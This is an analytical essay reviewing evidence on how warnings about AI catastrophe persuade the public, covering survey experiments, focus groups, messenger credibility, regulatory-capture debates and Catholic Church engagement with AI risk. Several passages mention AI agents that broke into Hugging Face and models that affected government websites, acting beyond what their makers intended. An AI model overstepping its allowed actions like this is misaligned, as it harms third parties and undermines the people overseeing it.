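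The student wrote only one article for each emotion, so some other feature of the articles could have caused the differences between them. The explanations involving credibility and confidence in regulation rest on what readers reported feeling and thinking, which the student could not assign at random. The student also tested many outcomes and urged caution in using the results. The strongest part of the study is the comparison with the control group, which shows that an article about AI catastrophe, hopeful or not, can raise both worry and support for regulation, at least for the few minutes such a survey takes.

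### Present harms first, or extinction?

Some critics think campaigners should not talk about extinction at all, even if it persuades people. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of the science journal Nature urged people to stop talking about an AI "doomsday" when AI already poses risks, and called such stories fearmongering. They feared that attention to a speculative catastrophe would come at the expense of people AI is already harming. Hoes and Gilardi call this the distraction hypothesis and designed their experiments to test it.

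If the hypothesis is right, people who read about existential risk should become less concerned about immediate harms. The table gives the change in their ratings of immediate harms compared with the control group. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without this correction, about three or four of 69 tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone.

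| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February 2024 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June 2024 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June 2024 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May 2024 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June 2024 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
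| Impact if they happen | May 2024 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | June 2024 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The distraction hypothesis predicts falls, but six of the seven changes are rises, though only one of these is clearly more than chance. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in May, which is larger than any of the rises but narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in June, when the researchers asked more people about the same outcome. "No consistent evidence of distraction" is a fair summary, and more accurate than the flat denial in the paper's title.

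*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the experiments, cites the result as proof that the common claim that discussing long-term risks distracts from present problems "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that such discussion does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

These ratings also don't measure part of the critics' concern. A participant can rate every harm as serious, but a parliamentary committee that spends its autumn on superintelligence has less time for facial recognition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but does not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Researchers could investigate that by examining budgets and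 parliamentary agendas, where one subject displaces another.

Trippenbach and colleagues also want campaigners to lead with present harms, but for nearly the opposite reason. They take existential risk seriously and think the public will help reduce it only if campaigners start with other concerns. Under their plan, stories about jobs and children make AI a higher priority for voters, and politicians respond with laws. If those laws require safety testing before release, independent audits and liability for damage, they will also restrain the systems that could cause a catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with the way separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security grew into a single environmental agenda.

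The plan's proponents acknowledge that it could fail. Politicians might ban chatbots for children, consider the problem solved and leave the development of superintelligence alone. A separate question is whether it is honest to talk about jobs in order to win rules meant to prevent extinction. The MaxDiff test covers only the first step of the plan.

A much larger experiment raises doubts about that step. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about the economic effects of AI and automation, and the others read no statement. All could then support one of three petitions on Change.org, each matching one of the statements.

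Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement, which warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions, raised this by 6.7 percentage points. But none of the statements made people more willing to sign a petition, and the optimistic and balanced ones reduced willingness by about 3 points. This difference between wanting intervention and being willing to act fits the Seismic focus groups, where people worried about their jobs but seldom connected the worry with politics.

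Battiston and colleagues also checked whether people who said they would sign did so. About 43% of the whole sample said they would, but about 3% signed on the website, or roughly 7% of those who had said they would. The MaxDiff results rest on people's own predictions, so they are probably a weak guide to behaviour.

The experiment is an imperfect test of the Seismic plan because its messenger was a politician, whom many people distrust. It also mixed AI with industrial robots and did not test a statement about children or extinction. A fairer comparison would give separate groups a message about jobs, children or extinction, give another group no message, and then count each group's signatures on the same petition.

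### Counterarguments, control arguments and a missing control group

Most of these experiments present only one side, but outside a survey someone usually argues back. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans that bear on this. The researchers asked people how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, showed each person one of eleven arguments, and then asked again.

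In the first poll, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur about once in 80 times. The researchers dropped the counterarguments in two later polls, and estimates moved up overall. They concluded that the counterarguments had caused the fall. This is likely but not certain, because they compared separate polls instead of randomly assigning people to see counterarguments or not. If they are right, a warning that persuades people in an experiment without counterarguments could fail in a debate.

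Even without counterarguments, the effect was slight. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points from 24%. With 100 people raising their estimate and 75 lowering it, chance alone would produce a gap that wide about 6% of the time, so the evidence that the arguments worked is weak. Only about 45 people read each argument, so any ranking of the arguments is tentative.

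With that caveat, the arguments that raised estimates the most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, including one about the speed of change. Arguments about AI as a new and rival agent came next. The success of the argument about speed is some evidence against the theory that people are too bad at judging exponential growth to take such warnings seriously.

The argument from expert opinion did worst. This argument was that experts give extinction a substantial probability, for example 5%. A reader of the results pointed out that many participants had started with a higher estimate, so the experts' figure may have reassured them. Half of the participants started at 11% or more. A campaigner who quotes a 5% risk to show how alarmed experts are could therefore reassure listeners who already think the risk is higher.

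The researchers made one of the eleven arguments deliberately weak. They introduced it as a reason to think that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It did poorly at raising estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. People who call a warning compelling may therefore be responding to something other than its content, such as its tone or a wish to be polite. The MaxDiff test relied on the same kind of judgement, although respondents had to choose among messages and so could not be polite to all of them.

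Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports one of the most encouraging results in the field. After about three minutes with a short text, 79 of 100 Americans became more concerned about catastrophic risk. Each person read one of four texts, about expert views, machines that take their goals too literally, an analogy for superintelligence, or a gradual loss of control. Wilson concluded that public concern about AI is easy to influence, but the study did not include a deliberately weak text for comparison.

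Wilson asked people how the text had affected their concern, but did not measure their concern before they read it. The five possible answers were "less concerned", "no change", and "slightly", "moderately" or "much" more concerned, so someone who answered at random would have a 60% chance of reporting more concern. Twenty of the 100 participants were Wilson's friends and family, who may have guessed what result Wilson hoped for.

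Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much the warnings contributed to the 79 percent of readers who said they were more concerned. Suppose another 100 people had read about AI and music instead, and 60 of them had said they were more concerned. The warnings would then have made a difference of 19 percentage points. If only 5 of the music readers had said so, the difference would have been 74 points.

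The comparison among the four texts doesn't have this problem, because all the readers chose from the same lopsided set of answers. On a scale from −1 for less concerned to 3 for much more concerned, the story of a gradual loss of control averaged 1.88, expert opinion 1.52, the superintelligence analogy 1.36 and literal goals 1.24. With 25 readers per text, differences this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time, so they are only weak evidence that concrete stories persuade better.

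Asking people about their views before and after they read is an improvement, but it doesn't replace a control group. *Paper Summary* describes an earlier study of messages about AI extinction that used this method with American and Dutch participants. All of them received the same intervention, so their answers could have changed simply because someone had asked them to think about extinction twice in a few minutes.

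### Why some people rejected the extinction statement

Experiments show how much a message changes people's answers, but not why some people reject it. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examines the reasons people give. Rethink Priorities had earlier found that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 and 26% disagreed. It then recruited 1,101 new participants online and asked them to give their view of the statement and explain it in their own words. The researchers sorted the comments from the 342 people who disagreed into themes, and a comment could belong to more than one.

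| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Approximate share of all participants |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 11% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 7% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 7% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% | 2% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% | 1% |
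| AI has no body | 0.6% | under 1% |

The most common objection was partly a response to the statement's wording, which placed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many people thought the comparison absurd. "It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote. Some who objected to the comparison still thought AI dangerous. The Center for AI Safety presumably chose it to show how serious the problem was, but these readers judged AI against pandemics and nuclear war and found it less serious. To learn whether the comparison did more harm than good, researchers would have to show a second group the statement without it.

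Others brought up a danger that the statement had left out, most often climate change. Younger people were more likely than older people to object that other priorities mattered more (43.3% compared with 27.8%). Yet in the Seismic result, 18-to-24-year-olds were somewhat more receptive to messages about extinction than most other groups. Young people may take extinction more seriously but still want governments to deal with the climate first.

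People who wrote that AI was not yet a threat often took that as reason enough to dismiss the risk. One complained that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not reliably take down a text message. This reasoning assumes that a system's present weakness is a guide to the next few years, as one would expect from people who underestimate rapid growth. A few may have had a better reason, which is that governments will have time to act once the danger is closer. Rethink Priorities suggests that campaigners explain why preparation has to begin early, which they can do without predicting a date for superintelligence.

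In the 2023 comments about control, several people believed that a program can do only what its programmers tell it to, and one asked why nobody could just switch a dangerous AI off. A campaigner could now answer the first point with the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents did something their makers had neither asked for nor intended, but that example would not explain why a dangerous AI couldn't be switched off.

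Rethink Priorities acknowledges that people do not always know why they hold an opinion. Some of these reasons may be justifications they thought of after disagreeing. A person who simply finds the idea ridiculous might write that climate change is more urgent because that answer sounds more considered. Amodei complained in January 2026 that warnings about AI had often sounded like science fiction. Only about ten of the 342 people who rejected this warning gave that as a reason, but more may have thought so.

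## Does it matter who gives the warning?

In most experiments on wording, people read a text with no particular speaker or one the researchers had invented. Outside an experiment, people usually know who is warning them, and they judge the speaker along with the words. Psychologists call the result source credibility. It depends on trust, meaning belief in the speaker's competence and honesty, and on likeness, the sense that the speaker shares the audience's values or way of life.

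A messenger can be strong on one of these and weak on another. A mechanic who says a car needs new brakes knows more about brakes than the owner does, but earns money if the owner agrees. The owner's brother-in-law has nothing to gain and may know nothing about brakes.

According to *Processing the papal encyclical through perceptual filters*, people interpret new information through their prior beliefs, their social identities and their view of the messenger, so they judge a claim partly by whether it suits their group's values. Most people can't check a claim about how companies train AI systems, so they have to rely on someone else, and they may reasonably prefer someone who shares their goals. But a messenger whom one group trusts for this reason may put off another group.

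Heads of AI companies know their technology, but many people doubt their honesty and feel they have little in common with them. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) collects complaints about them from both parties. John Curtis, a Republican senator, said it was hard to imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans". Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, said, "You cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe." One official accused Anthropic of "hiding the ball" because Amodei had attended a gathering with President Trump without mentioning safety incidents in which the firm's models affected government websites. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the agencies once its reviews were complete. Politicians have their own reasons for attacking unpopular executives, but Quinnipiac also found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the people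 who run AI companies.

The reasons for distrust differ by party. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* notes that conservatives have complained of ideological bias in mainstream chatbots, while Curi reports that Democrats have paid close attention to how friendly AI leaders have become with Trump. When Amodei defended Anthropic's models against the charge of political bias, he cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. He probably expected his critics to trust the think tank more than they trusted him.

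Landymore treats the Politico poll, in which more than half of Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity, as a sign that the public believes AI leaders. But if 74% distrust those leaders, at least 24% of Americans must both accept the danger and distrust the leaders. Those people may have got the idea elsewhere.

### The dial tests with Musk, Altman and Amodei

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message-testing firm Engagious, reports two rounds of focus groups that come close to testing company leaders as messengers. The firm recruited conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials while they heard a script in favour of regulating AI. The script began with familiar problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved on to catastrophe, and ended with six policies.

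In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and concludes that the revised script works with men and women of both ideologies.

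The break-in was not the only change to the script.

| Part of the script | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to fear catastrophe | Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Harm to people's minds | AI is making people dumber | AI is dehumanising |
| Resemblance to science fiction | Not openly acknowledged | Openly acknowledged |

Any of these changes could have helped. Participants who used AI had rejected the line about becoming dumber because they didn't think it applied to them. The line about dehumanisation scored much better, slightly more so with liberals than with conservatives. Listeners who aren't insulted early in a script may be more willing to accept the rest. After the August script acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood, participants brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* themselves. Engagious thinks the acknowledgement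 gave them a familiar reference point. It may also have weakened an objection that some of them were about to make.

These were only focus groups, and Engagious does not name a client or report how many people took part or whether the same people attended both rounds. It treats a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails" as its most important finding, so whoever paid for the work probably wanted to persuade people to support regulation. A client with that aim has good reason to want accurate results about which script works, but less reason to publish disappointing ones.

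The July result also doesn't show which executive put conservatives off, since the script named all three. Conservatives might have listened to Musk alone and dismissed Amodei, or they might dislike arguments from authority whoever the authority is. Engagious could have separated the effect of the executives' warnings from that of the break-in by using four otherwise identical scripts: one with the warnings, one with the break-in, one with both and one with neither.

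If the break-in did make the difference, one reason may be that believing it takes less trust than believing Altman's forecast. A listener who accepts the forecast has to trust that Altman can foresee what AI will do and has no ulterior motive for talking about it. With the break-in, the listener only has to believe that AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which OpenAI had admitted.

Participants supported the six policies in the first round whether or not they worried about catastrophe: testing by the Department of Energy, compulsory reporting of incidents, a "kill switch" for a crisis, tighter export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres. A campaigner who wants only these policies may not need to convince anyone about extinction, and so may not need a trusted messenger to make that case.

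Both conservatives and liberals had doubts about the government as well as the companies. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation". Some conservative men feared that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or officials to enforce them badly. Engagious also tried an optimistic script against regulation. Participants doubted many of its promises about health, food and the economy, just as they doubted some of the warnings.

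### Testimony against interest, or a sales pitch?

People tend to believe a statement that harms the person who makes it, such as an employee's admission that he broke the photocopier. Some commentators read the warnings from AI companies this way. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out that most businesses have always fought limits on competition, but Anthropic and OpenAI asked for limits within hours of each other on 30 November. They conclude, "Maybe we should believe them". Berkowitz (2026) describes the companies' calls in September for slower progress in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, and writes that the companies now put safety ahead of growth "even at a cost".

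Amodei makes a similar case for Anthropic, which he says has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. VandeHei and Allen add that the company recently pushed back its releases and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. These are real sacrifices if Amodei describes them accurately, though outsiders can't easily tell how much money the company lost from a delay or whether it had other reasons for it.

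The opposite reading is that the warning is good for business. A product that might overpower humanity must be very capable, which is what investors hope to hear. Karpf notes that Anthropic was boasting of a potential $30 trillion market while it prepared its share sale.

The warning could also bring regulation that suits the company. Economists call it regulatory capture when a dominant company shapes its industry's rules to its own advantage. David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's adviser on AI and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, has repeatedly accused Amodei of attempting it. The charge, as Kahn (2026) explains in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, is that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it can easily follow, and that these rules then eliminate start-ups and freely available models. The DMV is the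 American office that issues driving licences and is notorious for its queues.

Sacks's argument rests on fixed costs, which are the same for a large company as for a small one. If the law required a safety audit costing $10 million, Anthropic would spend about 0.015% of its annual revenue on it, based on its August rate of $65 billion a year. A start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half of its revenue. Sacks adds that a large laboratory can spread the cost over a single family of models, while businesses that adapt many small models for particular jobs cannot.

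Suspicion of Amodei's motives extends beyond Trump's allies. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, calls it fair to be somewhat sceptical about someone with so much money at stake. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to deny that AI needs regulation but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Noah, unlike Sacks, wants more regulation, so someone can allege regulatory capture and still accept that the danger is real.

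Amodei replied in a post on X in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the laws it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or level of spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. The start-up in the example would pay nothing under such an exemption. These exemptions are a good answer to the simplest version of Sacks's charge, and anyone can check them by reading the bills. They are less help to a company that has just grown past the threshold, which is the one most likely to become a serious rival.

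Exempting small developers makes a law less open to the charge of regulatory capture, but the law then covers less of the danger. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, particularly those people can download and alter. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for downloadable models while dealing with the risks specific to them.

Kahn largely takes Amodei's side. He points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though restaurants have to follow more rules than AI companies do and large chains probably find compliance easier. The comparison is limited because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a leading model. An industry with five or six leading companies could lose most of its competition if two of them gave up, whereas a city can lose a hundred restaurants to regulation and still have plenty.

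*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks told the companies to slow down and stop asking for anything in return. He would rather discipline AI companies through product liability, which makes them pay for harm they cause, than through a system of approvals. A company that slowed down without asking for a law would look more sincere, but it would fall behind competitors that carried on, and Amodei argues that only a law can make everyone comply. An executive who sincerely fears the technology and one who wants to keep out competitors could therefore both ask for a law.

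A little probability theory shows how much the choice of reading matters. A listener should update on a warning according to this rule:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it isn't).

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that the danger is real, and a 60% chance that an executive would warn about a real danger. If warnings hurt the executive's company, the listener might put the chance of a warning when there is no real danger at 10%. Hearing the warning then multiplies the odds by 6 and raises the listener's estimate from 10% to 40%. If warnings attract investors and favourable laws, the listener might put the chance of a warning without real danger at 50%, and the estimate rises only to about 12%. A listener can discount the warning in this way without thinking the executive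 is lying, because people who have spent years building something may sincerely overrate its power.

Conservatives in the July dial tests may have been more inclined than liberals to see a sales pitch. This is a guess, since Engagious does not report participants' reasons.

Critics also accuse Amodei of frightening the public. Gavin Baker, an investor, blames him for fuelling Americans' negative view of AI, and the Republican senator Bernie Moreno complained of "panic-inducing commentary" in a letter to him. Amodei replied to Baker that warnings are not the main cause of that view and that the industry faces "a crisis of trust", which it can overcome only by delivering benefits such as cures for cancer. If the July dial tests are any guide, Baker overestimates how much the people who sell AI influence conservatives' opinions of it.

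### What happened when a pope warned about climate change

Clergy have no AI products to sell, and believers may feel that clergy share their values. Their weakness is that few of them know much about machine learning. Researchers have studied a comparable case in detail, Pope Francis's June 2015 encyclical *Laudato si'*, which cited the scientific consensus on climate change and called for action as a moral duty. Boston University (2022) describes how American researchers rushed to collect data on whether there would be a "Francis Effect", in which conservatives, especially conservative Catholics, became more concerned about climate change.

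American Catholics were already divided along party lines over climate change before the Pope's encyclical. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope’s encyclical did not rally broad support for climate change* cites an earlier poll in which 62% of Catholic Democrats, but only 24% of Catholic Republicans, believed that people were causing climate change.

*Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* used national surveys with extra samples of Catholics. It found that views on climate change were more polarised among people who knew about the pope's climate encyclical. Liberals who knew about it were more concerned than other liberals, while conservatives who knew about it were less concerned than other conservatives. Conservative Catholics, whose political allies disagreed with the pope, tended to rate him as less credible on climate change.

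This doesn't prove that the encyclical divided people. People who follow political news every day are more likely both to have heard of an encyclical and to hold their party's standard view, so the same pattern could appear even if the encyclical had changed nobody's mind. The loss of credibility is harder to explain this way because it concerns the pope himself, but people who already disliked his politics may have paid more attention to the news about him.

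The Annenberg Public Policy Center got around part of this problem by surveying the same 602 American adults before and after the encyclical. Its press release, *Pope’s encyclical boosted his credibility on climate change, especially among liberals* (2017), reports that Francis gained credibility mainly outside the audience campaigners had hoped he would reach. One of the researchers said that "the Pope excited his base". Liberals who were already concerned about climate change agreed more with his message that it would hurt the poor most.

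The panel was too small to reveal much about Catholics. About a fifth of American adults are Catholic, so a typical panel of 602 would contain about 120 Catholics, and considerably fewer conservative Catholics. The margin of error for the 120 would be about 9 percentage points.

Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020) also used surveys of the same people before and after the encyclical, but they looked at how often people went to church and found a more encouraging result. Catholics who regularly attended church became disproportionately more likely to believe that global warming was happening, and also more likely to see climate change as a religious issue. Subtracting other Americans' change from the churchgoers' change would remove the effect of any weather news that raised everyone's concern equally.

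These findings can all be true, even though they look contradictory. Suppose that 40 of every 100 churchgoing Catholics are conservatives who become 5 points less likely to accept that warming is happening, while the other 60 become 10 points more likely. Overall acceptance among churchgoing Catholics then rises by 4 points, even though the two groups have moved apart. Regular churchgoers may also have heard about the encyclical from their own priest, while other people heard about it from political news. The messenger for churchgoers would then have been the priest, rather than the pope as political news presented him to everyone else.

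A religious leader who warns about AI could meet either response. Democrats and Republicans had been arguing about climate change for years before 2015, so a conservative Catholic could recognise Francis's position as the Democratic one. The partisan divide on AI is newer, and Democrats are now more likely to think development is too fast. If the divide widens, a bishop who calls for a slowdown will sound more and more like a Democrat to Republican parishioners. Nobody has measured this, and climate change may be a poor guide to AI.

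### Has anyone tested clergy as messengers on AI?

No published experiment appears to have given people the same warning about AI from a member of the clergy and from someone else. The closest study, by Toscano and Stone (2026), removed the speakers' names. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, their report for the Institute for Family Studies, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans about quotations from five public figures. Of voters, 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment" in their work, and 44% agreed with Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, that AI works against the working man. Fewer agreed with the other three quotations: 38% with a hopeful passage by Altman about scientific progress, 35% with a call by Sacks to cut red tape, and 32% with the investor Marc Andreessen's description of AI as possibly the best thing civilisation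 has ever made.

Voters didn't know who was speaking, so Leo's lead shows only that they liked his words. His quotation was also easier to accept than the others, since few people would object to engineers having moral discernment. None of the five quotations mentioned extinction or loss of control.

An Economist/YouGov poll did attach Leo's name to the statements it asked about. OSV News' *Poll* reports that 61% of Americans agreed with him that aspects of AI can do good if human dignity is protected, and 83% that AI systems have no body and feel neither joy nor pain. Comparing the 61% with the 60% for the anonymous quotation can't show whether the pope's name made a difference, because the statements were different. To test that, the poll would have had to show half the respondents the same statement without his name.

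The pope's name might well help a warning about AI. Verasight's *How Americans view Pope Leo XIV's role in politics* (2026) found that 48% of Americans viewed him favourably and 15% unfavourably. Yet 75% thought that if he voted in an election, he should not make his vote public. So people may welcome his moral guidance on AI and still object if he endorses a particular bill.

Researchers have used experiments to study religious endorsements of other causes. In *Pope Francis as an influential leader*, Ladini and Faggiana tested in Italy whether the pope's endorsement changes support for measures against poverty. *Vignette draft* plans an American experiment that would compare Catholic and Latter-day Saint leaders with politicians of the same faiths on immigration, race, international cooperation and the environment. It would measure separately how much authority people grant each speaker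 on the religious and the political aspects of an issue. That distinction is useful for AI as well.

The plan's weakness is that it uses real statements. In the immigration part, some people would read Pope Leo asking for compassion towards migrants, and others would read Vice President JD Vance arguing that too much migration destroys social solidarity. If the two groups answered differently, researchers couldn't tell whether the speaker or the argument caused the difference.

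### An experiment on pastors and scientists

To test the messenger alone, researchers would have to keep the warning the same word for word and change only the name and description above it. Suppose they want to know whether a pastor does more for churchgoers than for secular people. They recruit both kinds of people and randomly assign half of each to read the warning from a pastor and half to read it from a computer scientist. Everyone then answers whether the government should slow AI development. Made-up results might look like this:

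| Audience | Support after the pastor's warning | Support after the scientist's warning | Advantage of the pastor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churchgoers | 52% | 43% | 9 points |
| Secular people | 42% | 40% | 2 points |

The pastor's advantage is 7 points larger among churchgoers. This is the relevant comparison because churchgoers might have been more worried about AI from the start, which could by itself explain the gap between the 52% and the 42%.

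Detecting it takes many people, because each of the four percentages has its own sampling error and the errors add up. If n is the number of people in each group, p the typical share who say yes and d the difference to be detected, then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4p(1 − p) ÷ d².

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the study's power, its chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80%. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.07, the formula gives 7.84 ÷ 0.0049 = 1,600 people in each group, or 6,400 in total. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many people. Testing whether a pastor beats a scientist by 7 points among churchgoers alone would take only 800 people in each of two groups.

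To learn whether either warning works atall, the researchers would also need a group of churchgoers and a group of secular people who read no warning. Two more groups of the same size would bring the total to 9,600 people. Recruiting a narrower audience than churchgoers would also be hard. If one adult in ten is evangelical, for example, they would have to contact 32,000 adults to find 3,200 evangelicals, unless they used a survey company that already records its members' religion.

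The researchers can assign the messenger at random but not the audience's faith. If pastors do better among churchgoers, the cause could still be age, party or living in a small town rather than faith. To get some idea of why a messenger succeeded, the researchers could ask participants how competent, honest and similar to themselves they found the speaker. The experiment would also need several pastors and several scientists. With only one of each, a 9-point advantage for the pastor might just mean that people liked that pastor's name.

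## How did AI-risk advocates approach the Catholic Church, and what came of it?

In 2025 a small group of AI-risk advocates set out to win over the pope. John-Clark Levin, a researcher at futurist Ray Kurzweil's laboratory, Kurzweil Technologies, organised the group and half-jokingly called it the "AI Avengers". Hart's article for The Verge, *The race to AGI-pill the pope*, describes a loose network of about three dozen academics, scientists, policy researchers and priests who met online to work out how to interest the Vatican in AGI.

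They had practical reasons for choosing the Vatican. The pope leads 1.4 billion Catholics, and his diplomats can talk to both the United States and China, whose rivalry over AI worries many advocates. Leo XIV, elected in May 2025, is also American and has a degree in mathematics. He had spoken about AI repeatedly in his first days as pope, though not about AGI.

Levin asked the Vatican only to accept that AGI was possible and might come soon, and to hold a formal scientific consultation on it, probably through its academy for the natural sciences or the one for the social sciences. Pope Francis had done something similar for climate change. Levin insisted that AGI was not a sub-topic of AI. Treating it as one, he said, would be like studying the Industrial Revolution by looking only at the spinning jenny, an early textile machine.

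The network presented itself as a source of expert help. "We're not trying to suggest theological innovations," Levin told Hart. Levin also had a Catholic connection, since Leo had twice visited Levin's high school in California as head of the Augustinian order. But Levin said his first task was to "AGI pill" the Vatican, using Silicon Valley slang for convincing someone that AGI is a real and perhaps imminent possibility. A Vatican official who read that might have wondered whether the proposed consultation would be open-minded.

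In November 2025 Levin went to Rome for the Builders AI Forum, a meeting of people who make AI products for the Church. Its workshops covered subjects such as health care and education, so he organised a separate dinner and seminar about AGI. More people wanted to attend the dinner than the venue could hold. One seminar guest had a spare place at a group audience with Pope Leo and offered it to Levin, who brought a one-page letter. The Vatican then merged two groups and moved them to a larger room, and Levin lost his chance to speak to Leo. He handed the letter to a secretary and expected a form reply at best.

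Levin said everyone he had spoken to at the Vatican was receptive. This is weak evidence of influence, because people who come to a dinner about AGI are already interested in it, and officials can be polite without intending to act.

Campaigners on AI's present harms had more direct access to the pope that month. Transformer's *Can the Pope spur meaningful action on AI?* describes a conference on children and AI where Leo addressed executives from Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer, also attended. By December, observers expected Leo's encyclical on AI to focus on child safety, lost jobs and damaged relationships. If they were well informed, the Vatican had chosen this focus within weeks of receiving Levin's letter, or possibly before it arrived.

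### Benanti's case against superintelligence

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan, professor of moral philosophy and adviser to the Vatican, already wanted more than Levin was asking for. In October 2025, he had signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition on superintelligence, and in December he gave his reasons in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*.

Benanti's argument starts from human agency, the ability of people to direct their own lives and answer for what they do. People would lose that ability if they built a system nobody could control or handed machines too many important decisions, and he considers both morally unacceptable. He concludes that nobody should develop superintelligence unless scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably and the public clearly consents. He wants binding treaties and independent oversight to enforce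 such limits.

One condition can't replace the other, because engineers might learn to control a superintelligence that the public still didn't want, or the public might vote for one that nobody could control. But Benanti doesn't say how many scientists make a consensus or who would ask the public. If a few determined dissenters could block the consensus, his temporary ban would in practice be permanent.

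These are also the two conditions in the statement he had signed. He may have taken them from the advocates who wrote it, or he may have signed because he already agreed.

Benanti also makes a religious claim, that human intelligence has a "divine spark" which no algorithm can possess. One reader liked most of the article but worried that people would infer that a machine without a soul could never be creative enough to be dangerous. Benanti doesn't draw that conclusion, and a chess program can beat a grandmaster without feeling anything. His case for a ban doesn't depend on the soul, so an atheist could accept everything he says about control.

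### What Leo wrote

Leo XIV signed his encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"), on 15 May 2026, and it was released on 25 May. The signing fell on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers, according to the Vatican's release notice, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The new letter is 42,000 words long, according to Science Friday's *Pope Leo’s encyclical on AI, and the Vatican science advisors* (2026), which makes it about three times as long as its model, *Rerum novarum*.

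*Pope Leo's First AI Encyclical*, which Levin published the day the encyclical was released, is a long summary and critique for readers outside the Church. By Levin's account, the encyclical warns of automated surveillance of workers, biased algorithms that decide who gets a job or a loan, disinformation, and chatbots that gradually weaken people's desire for human company, among other dangers. Leo also writes about autonomous weapons and the badly paid people who label data and mine minerals for AI. He compares indifference to their treatment with the past tolerance of slavery, and asks pardon for the Church's delay in condemning slavery.

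Leo interprets these harms through Catholic social teaching, the body of thought that grew out of *Rerum novarum*. He holds that human dignity is a gift from God and doesn't depend on ability. On this view, a machine that outperformed people at everything would not reduce their worth. He worries about a society that values people by their efficiency and begins to treat the less useful as disposable.

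He values work for more than the wage, because people mature through it, support their families and learn to cooperate. He therefore thinks financial aid may be needed in emergencies but can't replace a job. He wants governments and companies to protect employment as a general rule and to plan for changes before jobs disappear.

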